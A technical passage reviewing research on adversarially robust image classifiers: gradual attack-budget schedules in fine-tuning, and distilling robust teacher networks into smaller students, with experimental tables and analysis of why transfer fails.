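In the experiments, $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. With a final budget of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, on attacks of about 1.3/255 at epoch 20, and on the full attack from epoch 37.

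Besides clean and robust accuracy, they reported expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^\varepsilon \mathrm{Acc}_u\,du.$$

They estimated expected robustness from tests at steps of 1/255. For example, if accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% at 1/255 and 40% at 2/255, expected robustness up to 2/255 is 60%. The table shows some of the results at 4/255.

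| Network and new task | Fixed budget, clean / robust | Gradual budget, clean / robust | Expected robustness, fixed / gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70% / 4.80% | 73.80% / 32.00% | 6.11% / 53.75% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80% / 1.60% | 90.90% / 74.10% | 2.23% / 84.33% |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% | 69.19% / 72.04% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.47% / 40.02% | 76.55% / 34.74% | 53.74% / 55.67% |
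| ViT, Stanford Dogs | 56.40% / 19.97% | 70.69% / 15.69% | 36.93% / 41.62% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. But it lowered robust accuracy at the full budget in nine of them, mostly where the fixed budget had already worked fairly well. At 8/255, where the fixed budget usually failed, the schedule lowered robust accuracy in only three combinations. The large improvements are not due to a weak attack, since the Swin transformer on Aircraft kept 31.40% accuracy under AutoAttack.

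Expected robustness is a suitable measure when perturbations of every size are equally likely. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 4/255 has little reason to stop at 1/255, so robust accuracy at the full budget measures security better. By that standard, the schedule made the ViT less robust on Stanford Dogs. The fixed-budget baseline may also have been poorly tuned, because Ngnawé and colleagues chose its learning rate and weight decay in 30-minute searches, while a single training run took 15 minutes to an hour.

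Similar trade-offs occur outside image classification. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) raised the probability of perturbing a robot during training. A higher maximum probability improved performance under attack but reduced it under normal conditions. A linear schedule keeps raising the probability even if normal performance is falling, so the paper also tested an adaptive schedule.

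### A distribution gap or an optimisation problem?

Suboptimal transfer may come from a gap between the inputs that the pretrained features suit and the adversarial inputs they receive during fine-tuning. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning in these terms, as adapting a model to the distribution of attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Cars, always with the same starting weights and a final perturbation budget of 4/255, and found that how the budget reached that value mattered greatly. This suggests that ordinary features can be adapted to adversarial inputs, because otherwise the path to the final budget should not matter.

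| Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget throughout | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Zero for 12 epochs, then full at once | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Zero for 12 epochs, then rising until epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Zero for 5 epochs, then rising until epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Rising throughout | 82.3% | 40.3% |

This is strong evidence of an optimisation problem. A distribution gap could still cause that problem, because a sudden jump in the budget changes the training inputs a lot at once, while a gradual rise divides the change into small steps. Checking this would require measuring the gap in the features throughout training, which Ngnawé and colleagues did not do.

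Their loss curves do count against a simple version of that idea. For about the first 20 epochs with a fixed budget, the clean loss was nearly as high as the adversarial loss. The immediate problem was that the network had not learned the task, so it failed on both kinds of image, much like the small networks of Mądry and colleagues that predicted one class for everything. A network that gives the same output for every image has no gap between its clean and adversarial outputs.

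Training time also matters. Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, compared 40 backbones on six small datasets, using two adversarial losses and a training perturbation budget of 4/255. When they fine-tuned for only five epochs, or trained only the final layer, robust backbones took the top three places. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, an ordinary ConvNeXt came first and the best robust backbone came ninth. This suggests that the advantage of starting from a robust backbone depends partly on fine-tuning being brief or limited. However, the ranking also counts clean accuracy and resistance to blur and noise. The ConvNeXt had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet than the robust backbones, and the comparison included only five robust backbones.

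Optimisation does not explain everything either. On Aircraft at 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues' gradual schedule brought an ordinary ConvNeXt to 78.4% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.3% of a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned at a fixed budget. But the ordinary network's robust accuracy was 38.0%, compared with 62.0% for the robust one, apparently because it still relied on more fragile features. On Cars, however, the ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt in the earlier table beat the robust ConvNeXt on both measures, with 74.1% robust accuracy against 68.4%. Robust pretraining is therefore not always necessary, at least when the alternative is pretraining on billions of captioned images.

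Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more directly in *The Geometry of Robustness*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, averaged the features of each class over clean images and over images attacked at 4/255, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean-adversarial similarity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.48 | 74.86% | 0.00% |
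| TeCoA, an earlier adversarial method | 0.72 | 52.54% | 24.40% |
| GRACE, their own method | 0.85 | 74.21% | 25.44% |

Both adversarial methods narrowed the gap and made the network more robust. GRACE narrowed it much further than TeCoA, but its robust accuracy was only one point higher, so the distance between class averages is a poor predictor of robust accuracy. It may better predict how much clean accuracy the network loses in becoming robust, though two methods are too few to tell.

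GRACE combines a penalty on differences between clean and adversarial features with training against small adversarial changes to the images and the weights. Chopra and colleagues tested the parts separately and together, using an average of robust accuracies and accuracy on naturally difficult photographs. Clean fine-tuning scored 8.2. Adding the feature penalty alone raised this to 8.6, the adversarial changes alone to 22.2, and both together to 22.4. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training against the adversarial changes.

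## Distilling a robust teacher into a student

Because distillation does not copy weights, the student can have a different architecture and far fewer parameters than the teacher. MobileNetV2, a common student designed for phones, has about 2.3 million parameters, while a robust WideResNet teacher can have 46 million. In the simplest version, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on clean images:

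$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x)\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $T$ is the fixed teacher, $S_\theta$ is the student, and KL is zero when their probabilities agree. Both networks usually divide their class scores by a temperature $t$ before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature gives softer outputs, making it easier to see which wrong classes the teacher gives more probability.

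### Matching the teacher on clean images

Like the loss in clean fine-tuning, this loss does not constrain the network on adversarial images, so a student can match its teacher on every clean image and still be fragile. Suppose the distillation loss on an image is zero and both networks give the correct class a lead of 2 over its nearest rival. If the absolute slopes of the teacher's lead with respect to each pixel sum to 10, an attack at 8/255 lowers that lead by about 0.3. If the student's slopes sum to 100, an attack of the same size lowers its lead by about 3.1 and changes the prediction.

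In practice, the outcome varies widely. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues distilled several robust teachers on clean images alone, then attacked the students with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Teacher → student | Teacher, clean / robust | Student, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.13% / 40.13% |
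| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet → MobileNetV2 | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet (TRADES) → MobileNetV2 | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.6% / 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet → MobileNetV2 | 59.90% / 28.36% | 25.54% / 1.30% |

The student acquired most of the ResNet-18 teacher's robustness without training on adversarial examples. The feature account suggests this is possible because a robust teacher relies mainly on robust features, so its uncertainty about a clean image reflects what those features can't determine. Using a faint pattern that would settle whether an animal is a cat or a dog lowers the student's loss when it trains on the true label, but not when it must reproduce the teacher's uncertainty.

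Goldblum and colleagues' other results fit this reading. When they gave the true labels just 1% of the weight in the loss, the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, and at 5% it fell to 9.65%. The adversarially trained WideResNet may have failed as a teacher for a similar reason. Its student was eight points more accurate than the WideResNet on clean images, which is hard to achieve by imitation unless the teacher's outputs on the training images were already close to the labels.

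In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet into MobileNetV2 and got 5.97% robust accuracy, whereas Goldblum and colleagues got 21.69% from a nearly identical teacher. Label weight probably helps to explain this gap too, since Shao's group gave the labels half the weight.

Goldblum and colleagues expected ordinary teachers to fail because adversarial images may follow a different distribution from clean images, one on which such teachers estimate probabilities badly. Students of an ordinary ResNet-18 did have 0.0% robust accuracy. But the teacher received no adversarial images in these experiments, so its behaviour on them cannot have affected the students directly.

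### Matching the teacher on adversarial images

The obvious remedy is to attack the student while it learns. Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially robust distillation (ARD) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\lambda t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(T^t(x)\,\|\,S^t_\theta(x+\delta)\right) + (1-\lambda)\, L\left(S_\theta(x),\, y\right)\right],$$

where the superscript marks outputs at temperature $t$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that PGD finds against the current student. The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. With $\lambda = 1$, their usual setting on CIFAR-10, the student learns to give on an attacked image the answer that the teacher gives on the clean one.

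Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show that this is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. KL differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the student, so the gradient with respect to the student's score for class $i$ is

$$S_\theta(x+\delta)_i - T(x)_i.$$

Unlike a network in ordinary adversarial training, the student has a finite target for the difference between its class scores. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05, the ideal difference between the student's scores for those classes is $\log 18$, or about 2.9. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps increasing it.

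Melis and colleagues also compared the objectives using the same seven-layer architecture for teacher and student, which rules out a difference in capacity. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| What the student matches | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (The teacher itself) | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Outputs, on clean images | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Outputs, on adversarial images | 77.08% | 41.64% |
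| Outputs, on both | 76.47% | 42.38% |
| Features, on adversarial images (with true labels) | 78.95% | 37.49% |

The student trained only on clean images lost almost all of its teacher's robustness, although the two had the same capacity. Goldblum and colleagues got a much better result, 40.13% robust accuracy, when they distilled one ResNet-18 into another. The two experiments differ in architecture, temperature and attack, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. At the smaller perturbation budget of 2/255, the clean-only student had 30.72% robust accuracy, compared with the teacher's 72.41%.

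In adversarial distillation, most of the student's robustness seems to come from its own adversarial training, and a robust teacher adds a few points by supplying better targets. Goldblum and colleagues adversarially trained a MobileNetV2 without a teacher and measured 46.90% robust accuracy. With adversarially robust distillation (ARD) and a robust ResNet-18 teacher, the same architecture reached 50.22%, more than the teacher's own 44.46%. With an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-18 teacher, it still reached 44.61%.

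On one graphics card, ARD took 41 hours, as long as adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took about five. A faster version of ARD, which uses each gradient to update both the attack and the student, also took about five hours. With the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, its student reached 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 50.42% for the full method.

### Matching gradients to avoid the attack

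Shao and colleagues tried to avoid the attack altogether. Since the clean loss leaves the student's slopes free, they add a penalty that ties them to the teacher's:

$$\mu \left\| \nabla_x L\left(S_\theta(x), y\right) - \nabla_x L\left(T(x), y\right) \right\|_2.$$

Matching the student's input gradient to the teacher's requires one gradient from each network instead of an attack with many steps. Robust networks' gradients also seem worth copying. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) notes that following such a gradient towards a class changes an image in ways that people recognise as features of that class.

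Shao and colleagues offer a proof that a perfect student would be at least as robust as its teacher if both networks are linear within the perturbation budget. But the proof has a gap, because a perfect student has zero loss on every training image, including zero cross-entropy with the label. Where the cross-entropy is zero, its gradient is also zero for any network, so matching the gradients would not constrain the student.

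Their second result is more useful. For any perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, the difference between the two networks' losses on the attacked image is at most

$$\gamma_S + \gamma_T + L(S_\theta(x), y) + L(T(x), y) + \varepsilon\left\|\nabla_x L(S_\theta(x), y) - \nabla_x L(T(x), y)\right\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest error of a linear approximation to a network's loss within the budget. Gradient matching directly reduces only the last term, so a student whose loss curves sharply can still fail. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient matching brought the student's gradients about as close to the teacher's as ARD did. However, for a budget of 8/255, $\gamma_S$ was 4.9 with gradient matching and 3.0 with ARD.

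| Method, WideResNet → MobileNetV2 | Clean | 20-step PGD, 4/255 | 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The teacher itself) | 84.92% | 72.28% | 56.68% |
| Clean distillation | 92.56% | 12.55% | 5.97% |
| Clean distillation with gradient matching | 93.03% | 30.16% | 17.81% |
| ARD | 91.65% | 49.49% | 20.73% |
| ARD with gradient matching | 90.67% | 52.58% | 27.50% |

Shao and colleagues call gradient matching comparable to ARD, which is fair at 8/255 but not at 4/255. Their comparison also puts ARD at a disadvantage by giving half of the weight to the labels. They acknowledge that ARD is more robust without the labels, though its clean accuracy is then considerably lower.

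On ImageNet, a robust ResNet-50 was distilled into a ResNet-18. Under PGD with a budget of 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, gradient matching raised the student's robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5%, compared with 59.4% for the teacher. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the student reached 9.2% and the teacher 49.0%. The student's smaller capacity explains little of this gap, because a student with the teacher's ResNet-50 architecture reached only 12.4%.

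Some of the gain may not come from transfer. When the teacher was an ordinary vision transformer with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003, the ResNet-18 student still reached 23.7%. That robustness cannot have come from the teacher, so the penalty probably also smooths the student, whatever the teacher.

Matching a teacher's features on clean images has the same limitation as matching its outputs. The learning-without-forgetting penalty of Shafahi and colleagues does this with some success, but the student starts from the teacher's weights, so it only has to stay robust. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) describes methods that match gradients or features on clean inputs as sacrificing robustness to avoid computing the attack. *Indirect Gradient Matching* still uses the attack and compares how much the two networks'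 outputs change between $x-\delta$ and $x+\delta$, which approximates comparing their gradients without computing them.

### Attacks that the teacher does not share

Adversarial distillation trains the student on attacks made against it, which closes the gap between its training inputs and the adversarial inputs it faces later. However, each network has its own adversarial distribution, so this training introduces a gap between the student and the teacher. A perturbation that fools the student may hardly affect the teacher, which may then be confident about the images that the student classifies least accurately.

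Lee and Chung noticed that stronger teachers often produced weaker students, so they distilled 15 public robust networks into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using six methods for each. For comparison, the same ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows six of the teachers.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, robust | Students, mean robust | Transferable images |
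|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 46.40% | 37% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

These results do not fit well with the explanation given in earlier work, which was the difference in capacity between a large teacher and a small student. Two teachers with the same architecture produced students almost four points apart, and students taught by a ResNet-18 did worse than those trained without a teacher, although the ResNet-18 was no larger than its students.

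The last column is Lee and Chung's proposed explanation. Let $\delta_S$ be an attack on the student and $\delta_T$ an attack on the teacher. They call a training image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\right) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\right),$$

so that the teacher's response to the student's attack is closer to its response to its own attack than to its clean output. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the correct one 0.99 on the clean image and 0.4 under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers this to 0.7, the two sides are about 0.78 and 0.18, and the image is transferable. If it lowers it only to 0.95, they are 0.04 and 0.70, and the image is not. The teacher still classifies the image correctly in both cases, so this is a weaker requirement than attack transfer.

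Teachers with few transferable images gave very confident outputs under the student's attacks, and their students suffered from robust overfitting. With RSLAD, students of the WideResNet-94-16 lost 5.44 points between their best and last epochs, while students of the WideResNet-34-10 lost 0.15. To check whether confidence caused the overfitting, Lee and Chung took one of the good teachers and mixed a growing share of the true labels into its outputs. As the share rose, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more about attacked test images, and overfitting increased. This is better evidence than a comparison between teachers, because everything else about the teacher stayed the same.

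Their remedy, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), multiplies the distillation loss on each image by the entropy of the teacher's output under the student's attack:

$$w_i = H\left(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. An output split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69. With ten classes, an output that gives one class 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08, so its image counts about a ninth as much as one with the even split.

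The method uses entropy as a proxy for transferability, since measuring transferability directly would require attacking the large teacher as well. Lee and Chung motivate this with a lower bound on the difference between the two sides of their criterion. The bound is $H(T(x+\delta_S)) + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability in $T(x+\delta_T)$. They concede that it can be uninformative for overconfident teachers. With $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound is never positive for any teacher and the case for using entropy is empirical.

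The empirical results are good. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. Indirect gradient matching is the best earlier method.

| Teacher's robust accuracy | Indirect gradient matching | SAAD |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| 63.38% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| 57.71% | 52.55% | 52.69% |

On CIFAR-100, SAAD raised robust accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58%. The image weights may not account for all of this gain, because SAAD also averages the student's weights over training, which can itself reduce robust overfitting. Choosing a suitable teacher still worked better than correcting for an unsuitable one. The older method using the 57.71% teacher beat SAAD using a teacher 16 points more robust.

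Transferability may not be the cause, because ARD and RSLAD failed with the same teachers even though they use only the teacher's output on the clean image as the target. The teacher's response to the student's attack never enters their loss, so it cannot affect the student. For these methods, a low share of transferable images probably reflects something else about the teacher, such as its confidence.

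### Images that a small student cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, treats the lack of transferable images as a symptom and traces the failure to training images that a given architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using two kinds of adversarial training and distillation from four teachers, with ten random seeds each. They called an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks, each taken at its best epoch, misclassified it.

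| Architecture | Unlearnable by all 60 | PGD training | Distilled from the 56.94% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The last two columns give the number of images that networks consistently failed to learn under one training method. Of the 50,000 training images, every MobileNetV2 failed to learn 8,979, but every WideResNet-34-10 failed to learn only 1,559. Most of the difficult images cannot simply be mislabelled, because the larger network should then have failed on them as well. However, since these are training images, a larger network might have memorised some of them instead of finding robust features. Capacity also appears to be only a partial explanation, since the last column shows that even the largest student failed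 to learn 9,682 images from a teacher that transfers robustness well.

Lee and Chung then analyse a simplified case. An image consists of patches, one of which contains the signal while the others contain random noise. For most training images the signal is $\alpha y u$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $u$ is a feature that the student can learn. For a few it is $\alpha y v$, where $v$ is a different, equally robust feature. The student is a two-layer network whose output simplifies to

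$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle w_r, x_p \rangle^3,$$

with every weight vector $w_r$ held perpendicular to $v$, so that the student is blind to this feature. Both teachers are robust and confident on images with $u$. One is also confident on images with $v$, while the other gives each label a probability of one half.

The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct label, $z = y f(X)$, is $\sigma(z) - q$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $q$ is the probability that the teacher gives to that label. On an image with $v$, the student starts with $z$ close to 0, so $\sigma(z)$ is about one half. The gradient almost vanishes if the teacher is uncertain ($q = 1/2$), but if the teacher is confident ($q \approx 1$), gradient descent increases $z$. The signal patch contributes nothing to $z$, so the student can increase $z$ only by memorising the noise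 in the other patches.

The theorem shows that, with high probability, the student learns $u$ from either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, the student's responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start of training, and its robust test error tends to zero. With the confident teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one image containing $v$, and its robust test error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - o(1)$, about as bad as guessing. It fails even though the test images contain only $u$, which it has learned, because an attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to any of them. A companion theorem shows that adversarial training with hard labels fails in the same way, since a hard label is equivalent to a teacher with $q = 1$.

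The theorem assumes that the student cannot detect $v$, so it does not show that small networks lack such features. It also allows very few unlearnable images, with the number growing at most logarithmically with the input dimension, whereas nearly a fifth of CIFAR-10 was unlearnable for MobileNetV2. During training, the attack may alter only the signal patch. Lee and Chung present this as an idealised setting that makes failure more significant, but an attack on the noise patches might also have reduced the student's reliance on them.

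Their experiments on photographs are more direct. They built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable for ResNet-18. As this share grew, robust test accuracy fell under PGD training and under distillation from a confident teacher, but it stayed stable when a less confident teacher was used with the same training images. The unlearnable images therefore lower robust accuracy only when combined with confident targets.

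This suggests choosing a teacher by measuring the average entropy of its outputs on unlearnable images. A single adversarially trained network can approximately identify these images. Across a collection of public robust networks, the student's robust accuracy correlated positively with the teacher's entropy and negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy. Lee and Chung then compared two teachers, with entropies of 0.059 and 1.882, across five distillation methods. The higher value is equivalent to an even split between six or seven of the ten classes.

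| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| Indirect gradient matching | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

These are AutoAttack accuracies after the last epoch. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, but the teachers differ in more than entropy. The low-entropy teacher is a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% robust accuracy, and the high-entropy teacher is a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71%. Overfitting also explains much of the difference between their students. Students of the low-entropy teacher lost 7.23 points between their best and last epochs, compared with 0.53 for students of the high-entropy teacher, so stopping at the best epoch would have roughly halved the difference under PGD.

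### The effect of student size

Even with a suitable teacher, smaller students are less robust. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) distilled a WideResNet-34-10 with 46 million parameters into students of four sizes. Their baseline method trains each student to match the teacher's outputs and intermediate features on adversarial images.

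| Student parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% |
| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% |
| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% |

The largest student scored nine points higher than the smallest. Changing the training method for the 11-million-parameter student mattered less, with results between 45.12% and 51.89% across ten methods. Ordinary adversarial training reached 47.76%. But Mądry and colleagues found that small networks are also less robust when they train without a teacher, so the nine points are not all lost in transfer. Measuring how much is lost in transfer would require also training a network of each size without a teacher.

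Takahashi and colleagues also added an ordinary teacher for clean images. A 21-million-parameter student that learned from the features of both teachers gained 1.15 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.16 points of robust accuracy. A 1-million-parameter student gained 0.69 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.74 points of robust accuracy. A small student apparently has less room for what the two teachers do differently, which may be the crowding that the superposition account describes.

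### Unshared attacks or missing features?

Results with the low-entropy teacher suggest that unshared attacks are not the cause of the harm. If they were, the harm should come through the teacher's outputs on the student's adversarial images, and methods that don't use those outputs should avoid it. ARD and RSLAD don't use them, yet they reached 40.07% and 38.40%, compared with 40.51% for AdaAD, which does.

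If missing features were the cause, confident answers should do harm mainly on images that the student cannot learn, and larger students should cope better with a confident teacher. The experiment with added unlearnable images supports the prediction about where the harm arises. But the ResNet-18 teacher whose ResNet-18 students did worse than TRADES is awkward for this account, since an architecture can hardly be too small for features that it has already learned. (The teacher might still have found them with different training data.)

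In another experiment, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and used two checkpoints from the run as teachers for new ResNet-18s. The checkpoint with the best test robustness reduced the students' overfitting, while the last one, which had overfitted, made it worse. The two teachers had the same capacity and differed only in how long they had trained. The last checkpoint was probably confident about images it had memorised, so the student had to memorise them too. Confident targets can therefore do harm even when the teacher has no robust feature that the student lacks.

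The two explanations are compatible, and in the simplified model a missing feature produces an unshared attack. The student's weights are perpendicular to $v$, so its gradient has no component along $v$, and an attack that follows this gradient leaves the feature intact. The teacher still uses $v$, so its prediction stays confident. On such images, a low-entropy teacher output under the student's attack suggests that the teacher relies on a feature the student cannot detect.

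A teacher may also stay confident because an image is easy rather than unlearnable, and then its confidence should be harmless. SAAD gives both easy and unlearnable images a low weight, but the theory of unlearnable images implies that only the unlearnable ones need it. One could test this by softening a confident teacher's answers only on the unlearnable images, and then only on an equal number of easy images that also fail the transferability criterion. If missing features or memorisation cause the problem, the student should become more robust only when the answers on unlearnable images are softened.
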